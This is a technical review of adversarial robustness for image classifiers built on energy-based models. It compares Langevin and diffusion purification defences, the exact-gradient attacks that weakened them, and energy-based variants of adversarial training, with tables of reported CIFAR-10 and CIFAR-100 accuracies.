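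Refinement moves an attacked image towards lower E(x), so it relies on low energy indicating a natural image from the training distribution. If unfamiliar images sometimes have lower energy than familiar ones during training, the effect of refinement may depend on when training stops. Clean accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it was about 92% both at checkpoints where familiar images had lower energy, as expected, and at some where they did not. Testing robustness on several runs and checkpoints would show how typical the published JEM model is.

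## Cleaning the input by Langevin sampling before classification

JEM's test-time refinement takes about ten Langevin steps, and the network that supplies the energy also classifies the result. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, ran 1,500 steps and passed the cleaned image to a separate, ordinary classifier. They wanted to protect existing classifiers without retraining them, so they trained neither network on adversarial examples. They measured 54.9% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. In 2026, Hill and two other researchers attacked a close copy of the defence with exact gradients, reducing the copy's accuracy to 6%.

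### The defence

The system classifies an image as follows:

1. Make 150 copies of the image.
2. Run 1,500 Langevin steps on each copy, with different random noise.
3. Classify every resulting image and average the logits.
4. Return the class with the highest average.

Each Langevin step computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + τ zₖ,

where U is the energy of the image alone, zₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and τ is 0.01. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise alone would move each pixel by about 0.01 × √1500 ≈ 0.39 over the whole run, some 12 times the usual budget of 8/255. The energy gradient counteracts this and keeps the image recognisable.

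Averaging matters because a single run can give the wrong class by chance. Suppose that, for one image, the correct logit exceeds the highest wrong logit by 1 on average, and this margin has a standard deviation of 3 between runs. A single run is then wrong 37% of the time, a ten-run average 15% of the time, and a 150-run average about 0.002% of the time. An attacker who checked a new ten-run average after each of 50 attack steps would almost certainly see an error, even if the attack had no effect. Hill and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the 150-run average was wrong.

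The energy network has fewer than 700,000 parameters, which makes such long runs practical. On one graphics processor, 1,500 steps for 100 images took about 13 seconds, so a decision based on 150 copies takes about 20 seconds.

### Training an energy for long runs

Most energy models of images produce realistic pictures after a short Langevin run but oversaturated ones if the run continues, and an ordinary classifier cannot label the oversaturated pictures reliably. Hill and colleagues avoided this by training in two phases. For the first 50,000 batches they used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight and quickly trains the model to produce realistic pictures in short runs. For the remaining 100,000 batches they used plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate, which gradually made the pictures from long runs resemble those from short ones. A model they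 trained only with Adam had poor clean accuracy after long sampling, and therefore poor robust accuracy too.

Langevin runs of up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, and the benefit levelled off at about 2,000 steps. Under an attack that did not account for the purifier, accuracy at 8/255 was 0.01% with ten steps and 78.91% with 1,500.

Under the same simple attack, JEM kept 9.29% accuracy without refinement and 12.55% with ten steps, so short refinement added little. Hill and colleagues suspect that poor second-order gradients weakened the earlier attacks through JEM's refinement, which would help explain JEM's earlier results.

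### Removing the attack but keeping the class

The argument for purification relies on Langevin dynamics erasing the attack while preserving the image's class. If the chain ran forever, the distribution of its final image would no longer depend on the starting image. This would erase any attack, but also the class, leaving 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

A chain of practical length is metastable, meaning that the image varies freely within its starting low-energy region but rarely crosses into another. If each region contains images of one class, sampling can remove the attacker's small changes without changing the object. Hill and colleagues found that the regions matched the classifier's classes fairly well, although the classifier was trained separately. Accuracy on clean images still fell from 95.30% to 84.12%, so purification also destroyed some information about the class.

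An attacker can still exploit this defence because the starting image, which the attacker controls, determines which region the chain is likely to enter. An attack can therefore succeed by steering enough runs into the wrong region, even if no visible pattern of pixel changes survives the sampling. Hill and colleagues also found that adversarial images had only marginally higher energy than natural ones, so the energy hardly distinguishes between them.

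Their second argument was that the sampling is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially. They measured this growth using the same noise in both runs and found that the sampling was just inside the chaotic range. This should make it hard for BPDA to find useful gradients, since each small change to the attack has unpredictable effects. However, the argument supports only gradient masking, not robustness. Strong amplification could even help an attacker who can calculate its direction.

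### The evaluation of 2020

Hill and colleagues attacked the whole defence with BPDA and EOT, taking 50 PGD steps and averaging each gradient over 15 purified copies. They repeated this from five random starts on the entire CIFAR-10 test set. One pass over the test set took about two and a half days on four GPUs.

The defence kept 54.90% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and 62.5% for the best adversarially trained network in the paper's table. Three earlier purification defences had scored between 0.48% and 15%.

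Further checks suggested that an attack with more computation would change little. Most successful attacks needed fewer than 50 steps, and averaging over more than 20 to 30 copies brought no gain. However, these checks kept the same approximate gradient, and the tests of deep equilibrium models showed that even 1,000 attack steps cannot make up for a wrong gradient.

Memory was the main obstacle to using exact gradients, because standard software stores the intermediate results of every purification step. In a later test on a 16-gigabyte processor, Du and colleagues ran out of memory beyond 150 Langevin steps, a tenth of the number the defence uses. Diffusion models have the same problem. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking five denoising steps of a model for 256 by 256 images took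 up to 25 gigabytes.

### What BPDA leaves out

The exact gradient passes back through the factors I − ηH that shrink or magnify disturbances in any descent, here with η = τ²/2. If gₖ is the slope of the attacker's loss with respect to the image after step k, and Hₖ the matrix of second derivatives of the energy there, then

gₖ = gₖ₊₁ − (τ²/2) Hₖ gₖ₊₁.

The attacker starts with the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies this formula 1,500 times, working back to the original. BPDA drops the second term, whose effect compounds over the 1,500 steps even though τ²/2 is only 0.00005. A constant curvature of 40 in one direction would shrink a small disturbance to about 5% of its size, and a curvature of −40 in another would magnify it about 20-fold. BPDA gives both directions the same weight, so it wastes much of the attacker's perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes.

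The MEFA framework of Du and colleagues applies the formula using gradient checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate images and their noise and recomputes the rest. For one CIFAR-10 image, 1,500 intermediate images stored as 32-bit numbers take only about 18 megabytes, and the noise takes the same amount. The method roughly doubles the computing time.

MEFA also searches for an adversarial example and tests whether it works in separate steps. It saves the attacked image at the end of the search, then purifies it again in 50 runs with new noise and averages the logits. Du and colleagues chose 50 runs because predictions had become stable by then. The test takes 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for the full attack, so testers can repeat it without another search. It also excludes attacks that appeared to succeed only because of one unlucky run.

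### From 54.9% to 6.08%

Du and colleagues attacked 510 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images with 100 PGD steps, averaging each gradient over 20 runs. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the Langevin defence classified 6.08% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 84.51% of clean images. PGD with an adaptive step size gave the same robust accuracy. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the defence classified 41.76% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 73.13% under BPDA.

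When Du and colleagues classified each attacked image from one run instead of 50, accuracy at 8/255 was slightly higher, at 8.43%, so chance errors in single runs do not explain the low figure. Most runs ended in a wrong class, and averaging them made the errors more consistent. The attack had steered the chain as a whole, which is the weakness in the metastability argument.

The attacked model was a new energy network that Du and colleagues trained with the same structure as the 2020 one but a smooth activation function. Retraining alone did not weaken the defence much. BPDA still left 49.80% accuracy on the smooth version and 53.50% on the original, and the difference may come from the attack, which used a fixed step size on the smooth version and an adaptive one on the original. With an adaptive step size, the smooth version kept 55.10%.

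### Why the activation had to change

The original network used leaky ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative values by 0.05. A network of such units is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero except at the kinks between the pieces, where it does not exist. Every Hₖ in the formula above is therefore zero, and the exact gradient through the purifier equals the BPDA gradient, so a full-gradient attack on the original model would have no advantage over BPDA.

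The purifier still responds to changes in the image, because when an image crosses a kink, the slope of the energy jumps and the next Langevin step changes direction. The derivative doesn't include this jump, and averaging derivatives over noise, as EOT does, doesn't recover it. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a smooth average under Gaussian noise, but its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so EOT's average of the slopes is also zero.

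Du and colleagues replaced the kink with a narrow curve:

0.51x + 0.49 √(x² + 0.0001) − 0.0049.

The slope of Du and colleagues' smooth function rises from 0.02 for large negative values to 1 for large positive ones, with most of the change within a few hundredths of zero. The second derivative there is no longer zero, so the attacker's gradient includes the purifier's response. Du and colleagues also argue that multiplying by 0.05 at each layer makes gradients vanish, but the minimum slope of their smooth function is even smaller, so the original function's zero second derivative is the better explanation.

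The 6.08% result shows that this type of defence can fail almost completely, but nobody has measured the original network's accuracy under an equally strong attack, so its 54.90% is only an upper limit. An attacker could use the original network for the forward pass and the smooth unit's derivatives for the backward pass, or generate adversarial examples on the smooth model and test them on the original. Du and colleagues report neither experiment and leave defences with non-smooth activations to future work.

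### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which replaces the long Langevin run with a diffusion model. DiffPure first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √α x + √(1 − α) ε,

where α sets the share of the original that remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown the attack, and the model should restore a natural image. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much can remove the object. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that more noise steadily reduced clean accuracy and that a moderate amount gave the best robust accuracy.

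DiffPure's developers computed attack gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time and needs little memory. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Du and colleagues found this attack very weak when they classified each attacked image using 50 purifications of it. On 100 images, accuracy fell only from 93.33% to 91.67%. The attack also took 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for MEFA.

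Lee and Kim (2023) had already questioned such evaluations in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. They proposed a surrogate attack that computes gradients through a version of the purifier with fewer, longer steps. In the test by Du and colleagues, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 50.59% and took only four minutes per image. *ADBM* (2024) then differentiated through the full purification process with checkpointing and measured 45.83% accuracy.

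This table compares three purifiers under the same attacks by Du and colleagues. All figures are averages over 50 purifications, and "exact" means PGD with exact gradients.

| Purifier | Clean | BPDA, 8/255 | Exact, 8/255 | BPDA, L2 0.5 | Exact, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin, smooth energy | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% | 73.13% | 41.76% |
| DiffPure (continuous time) | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% | 89.80% | 77.65% |
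| Diffusion in discrete steps | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% | 85.10% | 68.23% |

With an adaptive step size, the two diffusion models kept 42.75% and 35.29% accuracy at 8/255. They are clearly more robust than the Langevin defence, but still lose about half of their clean accuracy or more. On 100 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255, attacks using exact gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 22% with one classifier and 34% with another. Its developers had reported 40.93% and 44.39%.

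BPDA is especially misleading for diffusion models because they change even clean images considerably. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity function, whereas diffusion does not. It also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often redirects or smooths the attack's effects.

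### How much of the protection comes from randomness

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the method's robustness mainly to random noise, which keeps attackers from finding an effective attack direction. It tests the models without attackers' uncertainty about the noise and concludes that they have little ability to remove adversarial changes. As a remedy, it trains the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations.

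Another experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that randomness is not the whole explanation. They purified CIFAR-10 images with a discrete diffusion model trained on pictures of food. Clean accuracy was 82.75%, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for the model trained on CIFAR-10. If both models used the same amount of noise, the difference must come from what they had learned about images.

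Because purification is random, whether an attack counts as successful also depends on how the system is used. Suppose a purifier misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of runs. A majority vote over 50 runs would almost always be correct. But if the system purifies each submission once and the attacker can submit the image ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 89%.

The measured strength of an attack can depend heavily on how accuracy is calculated. *DiffAttack* adds a second loss that pushes the intermediate images away from their normal path, and it reported 46.88% accuracy for DiffPure under this attack. Du and colleagues ran the same attack, averaged over 50 new purifications per image, and measured 61.57%. They warn that stopping at the first misclassified run can make an attack look stronger than it is.

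Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised the opposite concern in *DiffHammer*, arguing that testing each image once underestimates the risk from repeated submissions. They also argued that averaging the gradients of all purification runs can make an attack ineffective, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable runs.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) agreed about repeated submissions but disagreed about the need for special attacks. They found faults in every earlier checkpointing program they examined. In some, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others left out guidance, an extra term that steers purification towards the input. Some newer defences start from pure noise and use the input only through guidance, so an attack that omits it misses all of the input's influence.

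Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients, averaged over as many as 128 runs, and found that standard attacks worked better than the special ones. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when the attacker needed only one failure among several purifications to succeed. A majority vote over several purifications gave partial protection against attacks with a per-pixel or L2 budget. They then attacked with smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which reduced accuracy to about zero even with a majority vote. This attack uses a perceptual measure of change, so the result is not directly comparable with the 42.75% that Du and colleagues measured at 8/255.

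Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attack through the purifier acts on the diffusion model's denoising as well as on the classifier. This contradicts the view that the purifier is a fixed filter that always returns natural images. The proof doesn't establish how large a change the attacker needs, so the measurements are still necessary.

### Newer purifiers

*NADD* (2026) strengthens the noise in diffusion purification and uses only 38 denoising steps, few enough to test with full gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, return to a search over images. At each step, their program adds a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another, then denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed estimate u_f and the other a coarse estimate u_c. The program moves the image towards

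u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

where γ sets how much detail to restore. The coarse estimate should contain less of the attack, while the fine one preserves details that the classifier needs. Wesego and Rooshenas report higher robust accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers under per-pixel attacks. L2 attacks were harder to correct without additional terms.

Their method is also easy to test incorrectly. To save computation, the defence treats the target as fixed while it updates the image. If an attack does the same, its gradient omits how the denoised images depend on the input. With plain gradient descent, each step then contributes only a constant factor, so the attack follows the same direction as BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that such errors can severely inflate measured robustness, and they keep the higher-order gradients in their own tests.

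Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested purifiers in front of a vision-language model that chooses products on web pages. The attacker could change every pixel of one product photo by up to 64/255. Diffusion purification kept 85.0% accuracy on 60 pages, while the best simple transformation that reduced clean accuracy no more than diffusion did kept 40.0%. Varying the noise level across the image protected the model no better than one fixed level. In this test the attacker knew the model but not the purifier, so the closest comparison is the 78.91% that Hill and colleagues measured when their attack ignored the Langevin run. Lin and colleagues also optimised attacks through the purifier and treat accuracy under those attacks as an upper limit on robustness.

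## Adversarial training as a way to reshape the energy surface

Adversarial training changes the classifier in advance so that small changes to an image are less likely to change its prediction, whereas a purifier leaves the classifier as it is and alters the attacked image at test time. The trained network classifies an image in a single pass, without a search. Since 2021, several groups have tried to explain or improve adversarial training by treating the network's logits as energies.

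### Two training loops side by side

As Yang and Ji noted in their work on JEM++, energy training resembles adversarial training, but the two loops differ at every step.

| | Energy training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the search | Noise or an earlier sample | A labelled training image |
| Direction | Towards lower energy | Towards higher classification loss |
| Limit | None | The perturbation budget |
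| Correction | Raise the sample's energy and lower that of real images | Lower the loss at the attacked image |

Energy training therefore mainly helps remove false minima, which may lie far from any photograph, while adversarial training helps flatten steep slopes right beside the photographs.

The weight updates also have a similar form. If x* is the attacked image and y its correct label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ is

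∇θ E(x*, y) − Σ p(k | x*) ∇θ E(x*, k), summed over the classes k.

Suppose the attack has lowered the correct class's probability to 10% and raised one wrong class's to 90%. The update then lowers the correct class's energy and raises the wrong class's, each with weight 0.9. Energy training similarly lowers the energy of real images and raises that of generated ones, whereas adversarial training compares labels for the same image. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) builds a common framework for adversarial training and sampling, with or without labels.

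The weights in this update cancel, so the update does not control the overall level of the energies. Zhu and colleagues observed this during 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Each attack raised E(x, y) and the next update lowered it again, but the updates' effect on the input energy E(x) fluctuated around zero.

### What an attack does to each energy

The cross-entropy loss is the difference between these two energies:

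−log p(y | x) = E(x, y) − E(x).

An attacker can raise the loss by raising the energy of the correct class, by lowering E(x), or both. E(x) is always below the lowest class energy, and it falls when a wrong class becomes a much better fit. In the two-class example, the attack worked by hand lowered the energy difference by 0.63, which it could have done in several ways:

| | Correct class | Wrong class | E(x) | Loss |
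|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Attack lowers the wrong energy | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Attack moves both equally | 1.315 | 1.085 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Attack raises the correct energy | 1.63 | 1.40 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

All three attacks cause the same error with the same confidence, yet E(x) falls, barely changes or rises.

PGD usually lowers E(x) on ordinary classifiers. Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found that images attacked with PGD had much lower E(x) than natural images, and that more attack steps lowered it further. By the network's own energy, the attacked images are more typical than natural ones. A defence that moves inputs towards lower E(x) therefore cannot assume that an attack has raised it.

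Beadini and Masi used the difference to detect attacks, by rejecting any image whose E(x) was below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 this caught 98.38% of PGD images at a budget of 8/255 and wrongly rejected 1.62% of natural ones. They then defeated their own detector by adding λE(x) to the attack's objective, with λ = 1.2. Substituting the split loss shows what this does:

E(x, y) − E(x) + 1.2 E(x) = E(x, y) + 0.2 E(x).

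Lowering E(x) no longer improves the attack's objective. The attack still reduced accuracy to zero within a few steps, and the energies of attacked and natural images now largely overlapped.

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to other attacks on a non-robust network. Targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, tended to raise E(x). The Carlini–Wagner and Square attacks left the distribution of E(x) almost unchanged. E(x) therefore depends on the attack's objective and is a poor guide to whether the attack succeeded.

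### JEAT and the flat region around the data

To study how adversarially trained classifiers generate images, Zhu and colleagues plotted E(x, y) around a CIFAR-10 photograph, moving the image in two random directions. For an ordinary classifier, the surface was steep and the energy was lowest away from the photograph. After adversarial training, the surface was flatter and lower near the photograph. This explains how descent on the energy can produce realistic images, but it is weak evidence about attacks, because pixel changes in a random direction add up to a much smaller effect than changes in a direction an attacker chooses.

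Random noise in training had a similar effect on generation. When Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images, stronger noise led to more recognisable generated objects. They describe the noise as a "blind" adversarial direction, which also reaches points of high energy but requires a larger change.

Their own method, joint energy adversarial training (JEAT), acts on E(x, y) directly. For each training image, it:

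1. Starts at a random point within the budget and takes one large step that raises E(x, y).
2. Runs Langevin dynamics to generate a separate image with low E(x).
3. Updates the weights to classify the attacked image correctly, lower its E(x) and raise that of the generated image.

Dropping E(x) from the attack did not weaken it. Raising E(x, y) alone reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 0.11%, compared with 0.12% for the usual attack on the loss.

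JEAT reached 85.16% accuracy on clean images and 30.55% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. JEM's network scored 6.11% in the same test, so adding attacked images to training helped considerably. But JEAT was slightly less robust than IGEBM, which scored 32.19%, and far less robust than networks given standard adversarial training, which usually classify about half of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks of this size. JEAT trains against a one-step attack, which may be part of the reason.

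### How smooth the energy of robust classifiers is

Mirza and colleagues report that more robust classifiers have smoother energy surfaces. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images on eight published classifiers, with robust accuracies from 49.25% to 70.69%, and recorded how much E(x) and E(x, y) changed from each image to its attacked version. In the classifiers with higher robust accuracy, these changes tended to be closer to zero and to vary less between images.

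Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this measure gives no upper limit on the slope, because it samples only one attacked point per image.

The measure also depends on the scale of the energies, which does not affect decisions. If robust networks have smaller logits, their surfaces will look smoother for that reason alone. Dividing each change by the image's energy gap would remove this effect.

Mirza and colleagues call the relation a correlation. Their intuition is that PGD strongly distorts the energy near an image, so a network that has to classify both the original and the attacked image correctly must make their energies similar again. On this view, smoothness results from training against attacks. Their comparison does not test whether smoothing the energy by itself would make a classifier robust.

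A smooth E(x) is not sufficient for robustness, since the attack that moved both class energies by equal amounts flipped the decision while changing E(x) by only 0.01. It is also not necessary, since adding a constant to every class energy changes E(x) but not the decision.

The same point limits the energy reading of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when an attack changes the class probabilities. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, multiplied by a constant β. Mirza and colleagues rewrite it as

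KL = Σ p(k | x) [E(x*, k) − E(x, k)] + E(x) − E(x*).

The TRADES penalty compares energies between classes and does not require a clean image and its attacked version to have the same E(x). If an attack raises every class energy by 5, the class-energy part of the formula grows by 5 and the E(x) part falls by 5, so the penalty stays zero. The presence of the change in E(x) in the formula has been taken as evidence that TRADES aligns the energies of the two images, but any alignment must come from how the network learns.

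The alignment seems to occur in practice. Mirza and colleagues found that, during standard adversarial training, E(x) was similar for training images and their attacked versions until late in training, when the two diverged sharply. At the same time, the network began to make more errors on attacked test images, which is known as robust overfitting. With TRADES, the energy difference stayed almost constant and overfitting was much milder. The divergence may be a useful warning sign, even if it does not cause the errors.

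They also used E(x) to decide how much weight each training image should have. In an earlier experiment, leaving out correctly classified images with high energy had damaged robustness about as much as leaving out misclassified ones. Their method, weighted energy adversarial training (WEAT), multiplies each image's loss by

1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|)),

which favours images whose energy is close to zero.

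Mirza and colleagues compared two versions of WEAT, which weights images by energy, with TRADES on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the more robust version barely improved accuracy under AutoAttack (49.75%, compared with 49.46% for TRADES) and lost 1.9 percentage points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy under AutoAttack a little (25.63%, compared with 24.29%), with almost equal clean accuracy.

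### EB-JDAT: modelling clean and attacked images together

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, tried to reduce the energy differences directly. They found that adversarial training brings the energies of clean and attacked images together, whereas JEM brings those of clean and generated images together. Their method, energy-based joint distribution adversarial training (EB-JDAT), tries to do both. If x̃ is the attacked version of x, it maximises

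log p(x, x̃, y) = log p(y | x̃, x) + log p(x̃ | x) + log p(x).

The classification term is the usual cross-entropy loss on attacked images. The term log p(x) is JEM's energy training with Langevin samples. For log p(x̃ | x), Jiang and colleagues use a search and a correction:

min over θ of max over x̃ of [E(x̃ | x) − E(x)].

The search takes five steps that raise the energy of the attacked image within a per-pixel budget. The update then reduces the difference in energy between the attacked image and the original. As in JEAT, the search raises the energy of the correct class and leaves out the input energy.

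The published update formulas appear to contain an error. JEM's term should lower the energy of real images relative to generated ones, while the new term should raise the energy of real images relative to attacked ones. Jiang and colleagues print both gradients with the same sign, so one of them cannot match their method. Anyone reproducing the results would have to check the released code.

At test time, EB-JDAT is an ordinary classifier with no refinement, so attackers can use standard PGD. Jiang and colleagues built it on both JEM++ and SADA-JEM and compared it with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

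| Training method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.10% | 0.06% | 0% |
| TDAT | 82.25% | 56.03% | 54.06% |
| DHAT-CFA | 84.49% | 62.38% | 54.05% |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74% | 60.16% | 55.52% |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.30% | 64.88% | 64.78% |
| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 90.37% | 68.76% | 66.12% |

The paper's introduction gives 68.76% as the AutoAttack result, but the detailed results show that this figure comes from PGD. Even the lower AutoAttack figure is more than ten percentage points above the best of the other methods, and clean accuracy is also higher. EB-JDAT also led on CIFAR-100, with 35.57% under AutoAttack, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images, with 32.40%.

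### How much the energy terms contribute

Jiang and colleagues measured each term's contribution by removing that term from the JEM++ version. FID, in the last column, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

| Terms used in training | Clean | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of attacked images only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Plus alignment of clean and attacked energies | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
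| Plus JEM's energy training | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

Together, the energy terms raised robust accuracy by 1.65 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.42. Without these terms, the network was already about seven points more robust than LAS-AWP, even though Jiang and colleagues describe this version as standard adversarial training. Most of EB-JDAT's robustness advantage over LAS-AWP must therefore come from another part of the training setup, which they do not identify.

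The energy terms clearly improved image generation and stability. The version without them collapsed at epoch 41, while the others completed their 100 epochs. The early collapse may also have lowered that version's accuracy. If so, the direct effect of the energy terms on robustness is even smaller.

This experiment is the closest available test of whether smoothing the energy causes robustness. The alignment term acts directly on the difference that Mirza and colleagues measured, and adding it raised robust accuracy by less than two points. Smoothing therefore adds at most a little robustness to a network that is already trained on attacked images.

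Among models that can generate images, EB-JDAT is much more robust than its predecessors but does not produce the best images:

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 |
| SADA-JEM | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 |
| EB-JDAT on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |
| EB-JDAT on SADA-JEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 |

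Adding EB-JDAT to SADA-JEM more than doubled robust accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points and clearly worsened image quality. The robust accuracy of SADA-JEM alone is well above JEM's 4.28% but only about half of what adversarial training usually achieves, which shows how far flatness in the weights can help. The 41.06% for JEM++ is harder to explain, because the original JEM++ paper reported robustness similar to JEM's.

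WEAT's image quality, as measured by FID, depends heavily on where the Langevin search begins. Mirza and colleagues start it from the main patterns of variation within a class and reach an FID of 30.74. With the starting points that Jiang and colleagues use for JEM++, the same model has an FID of 177.92. Jiang and colleagues also list WEAT's robust accuracy as 49.02%, the same as the ResNet-18 result, so their comparison appears to use a smaller network for WEAT than for EB-JDAT.

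### Checks for gradient masking

Jiang and colleagues ran several checks on the JEM++ version, and the results are evidence against severe gradient masking. AutoAttack's adaptive PGD with the cross-entropy loss left 68.43% accuracy after one step, 64.97% after ten and 64.32% after fifty. The model's accuracy also fell as the perturbation budget grew, from 80.28% at 4/255 to 2.29% at 32/255. The gradient-free Square attack left 70.72%, so it was weaker than the gradient attack.

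However, FAB, the component of AutoAttack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, clearly failed. It left accuracy at 90.52%, about the same as on clean images. The adaptive PGD attack found errors for roughly a quarter of the images within the same budget, so FAB should have found many of them. Jiang and colleagues do not explain this result.

AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the PGD figure by 4.6 points for LAS-AWP and 8.3 points for DHAT-CFA, but by only 0.1 points for EB-JDAT on JEM++. PGD may already have come close to the worst case for EB-JDAT, or AutoAttack may have been less effective against it than usual. The published breakdown lists no targeted attacks, so a useful next test would be to target each wrong class in turn.

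The transfer test is difficult to interpret because Jiang and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget. They made adversarial examples against another adversarially trained network, and EB-JDAT classified about 39% of them correctly. If the budget was 8/255, the transferred examples were far more damaging than the white-box attack, which would be a strong sign of masking. But the budget was probably larger, because TRADES classified only about 22% correctly in the same test, well below its usual white-box accuracy. A budget of 16/255 would fit, since the white-box attack at that size leaves EB-JDAT with 30.63% accuracy, lower than in the transfer test.

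They report these checks only for the JEM++ version, although the version based on SADA-JEM has the highest robust accuracy.

### Comparison with the strongest adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training improves considerably with more data. One common approach adds images from a diffusion model to the training set. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, Better DM used one million generated images with the same WideResNet-28-10 and reached 91.12% clean accuracy and 63.35% under AutoAttack. EB-JDAT's best run was 3 points more robust and 0.7 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100 the two were equally robust, at about 35.6%.

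EB-JDAT is competitive for its size and for a method without extra data, but the best CIFAR-10 results from adversarial training alone are higher. Among the published classifiers that Mirza and colleagues examined in 2024, two networks trained with generated images, a Better DM model and IKL, had 70.69% and 67.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, which the public benchmark RobustBench uses to rank defences. Nobody has shown whether EB-JDAT's energy terms would still help a larger network trained on generated images.

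Progress is slower without such images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 with an added defence called EMFF has 86.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.10% under the strongest attack. For CIFAR-100, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports 58.16% clean and 29.08% robust accuracy for AWP, a variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the weights. Jiang and colleagues report nearly the same figures for AWP on a slightly smaller network (57.94% and 28.90%), so they do not seem to have weakened that baseline.

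*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, which Knopov cites alongside EB-JDAT, combines the two kinds of training and also aims to unify classification and generation.

### Training cost and attacks outside the budget

EB-JDAT took 32 hours to train on one graphics processor with JEM++ and 67 hours with SADA-JEM. Jiang and colleagues estimate that Better DM would take about 1,440 hours on the same hardware. They timed single batches and multiplied by the full schedule of 400 epochs with a million extra images. The comparison shows how much training time the extra data adds, but they give no training time for plain adversarial training, so it is unclear how much the energy terms add.

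Each EB-JDAT update runs both a Langevin search and a five-step attack. Jiang and colleagues tried one to twenty attack steps and chose five as a compromise between finding strong adversarial examples and avoiding collapse. Training becomes less stable on large, varied images, and they have not trained EB-JDAT on the full ImageNet dataset. Adversarial training alone has been run on the full dataset, in one case taking 38 hours on 128 processors.

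EB-JDAT's clean accuracy is also still substantially lower than that of ordinary training, by 5.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on CIFAR-100. The other networks adversarially trained without generated images lose more, but the loss affects every user, whether or not anyone attacks the system.

Protection weakens quickly when attacks exceed the budget used in training. Raising the attack budget from the training level of 8/255 to 16/255 cuts the accuracy of EB-JDAT on JEM++ from 64.46% to 30.63%. Other kinds of change, such as the spatial distortions used to test diffusion classifiers, can do even more damage, but Jiang and colleagues report only attacks with a per-pixel budget. Testing EB-JDAT against L2 attacks and spatial distortions, with and without its energy terms, would show whether those terms protect against a wider range of attacks.
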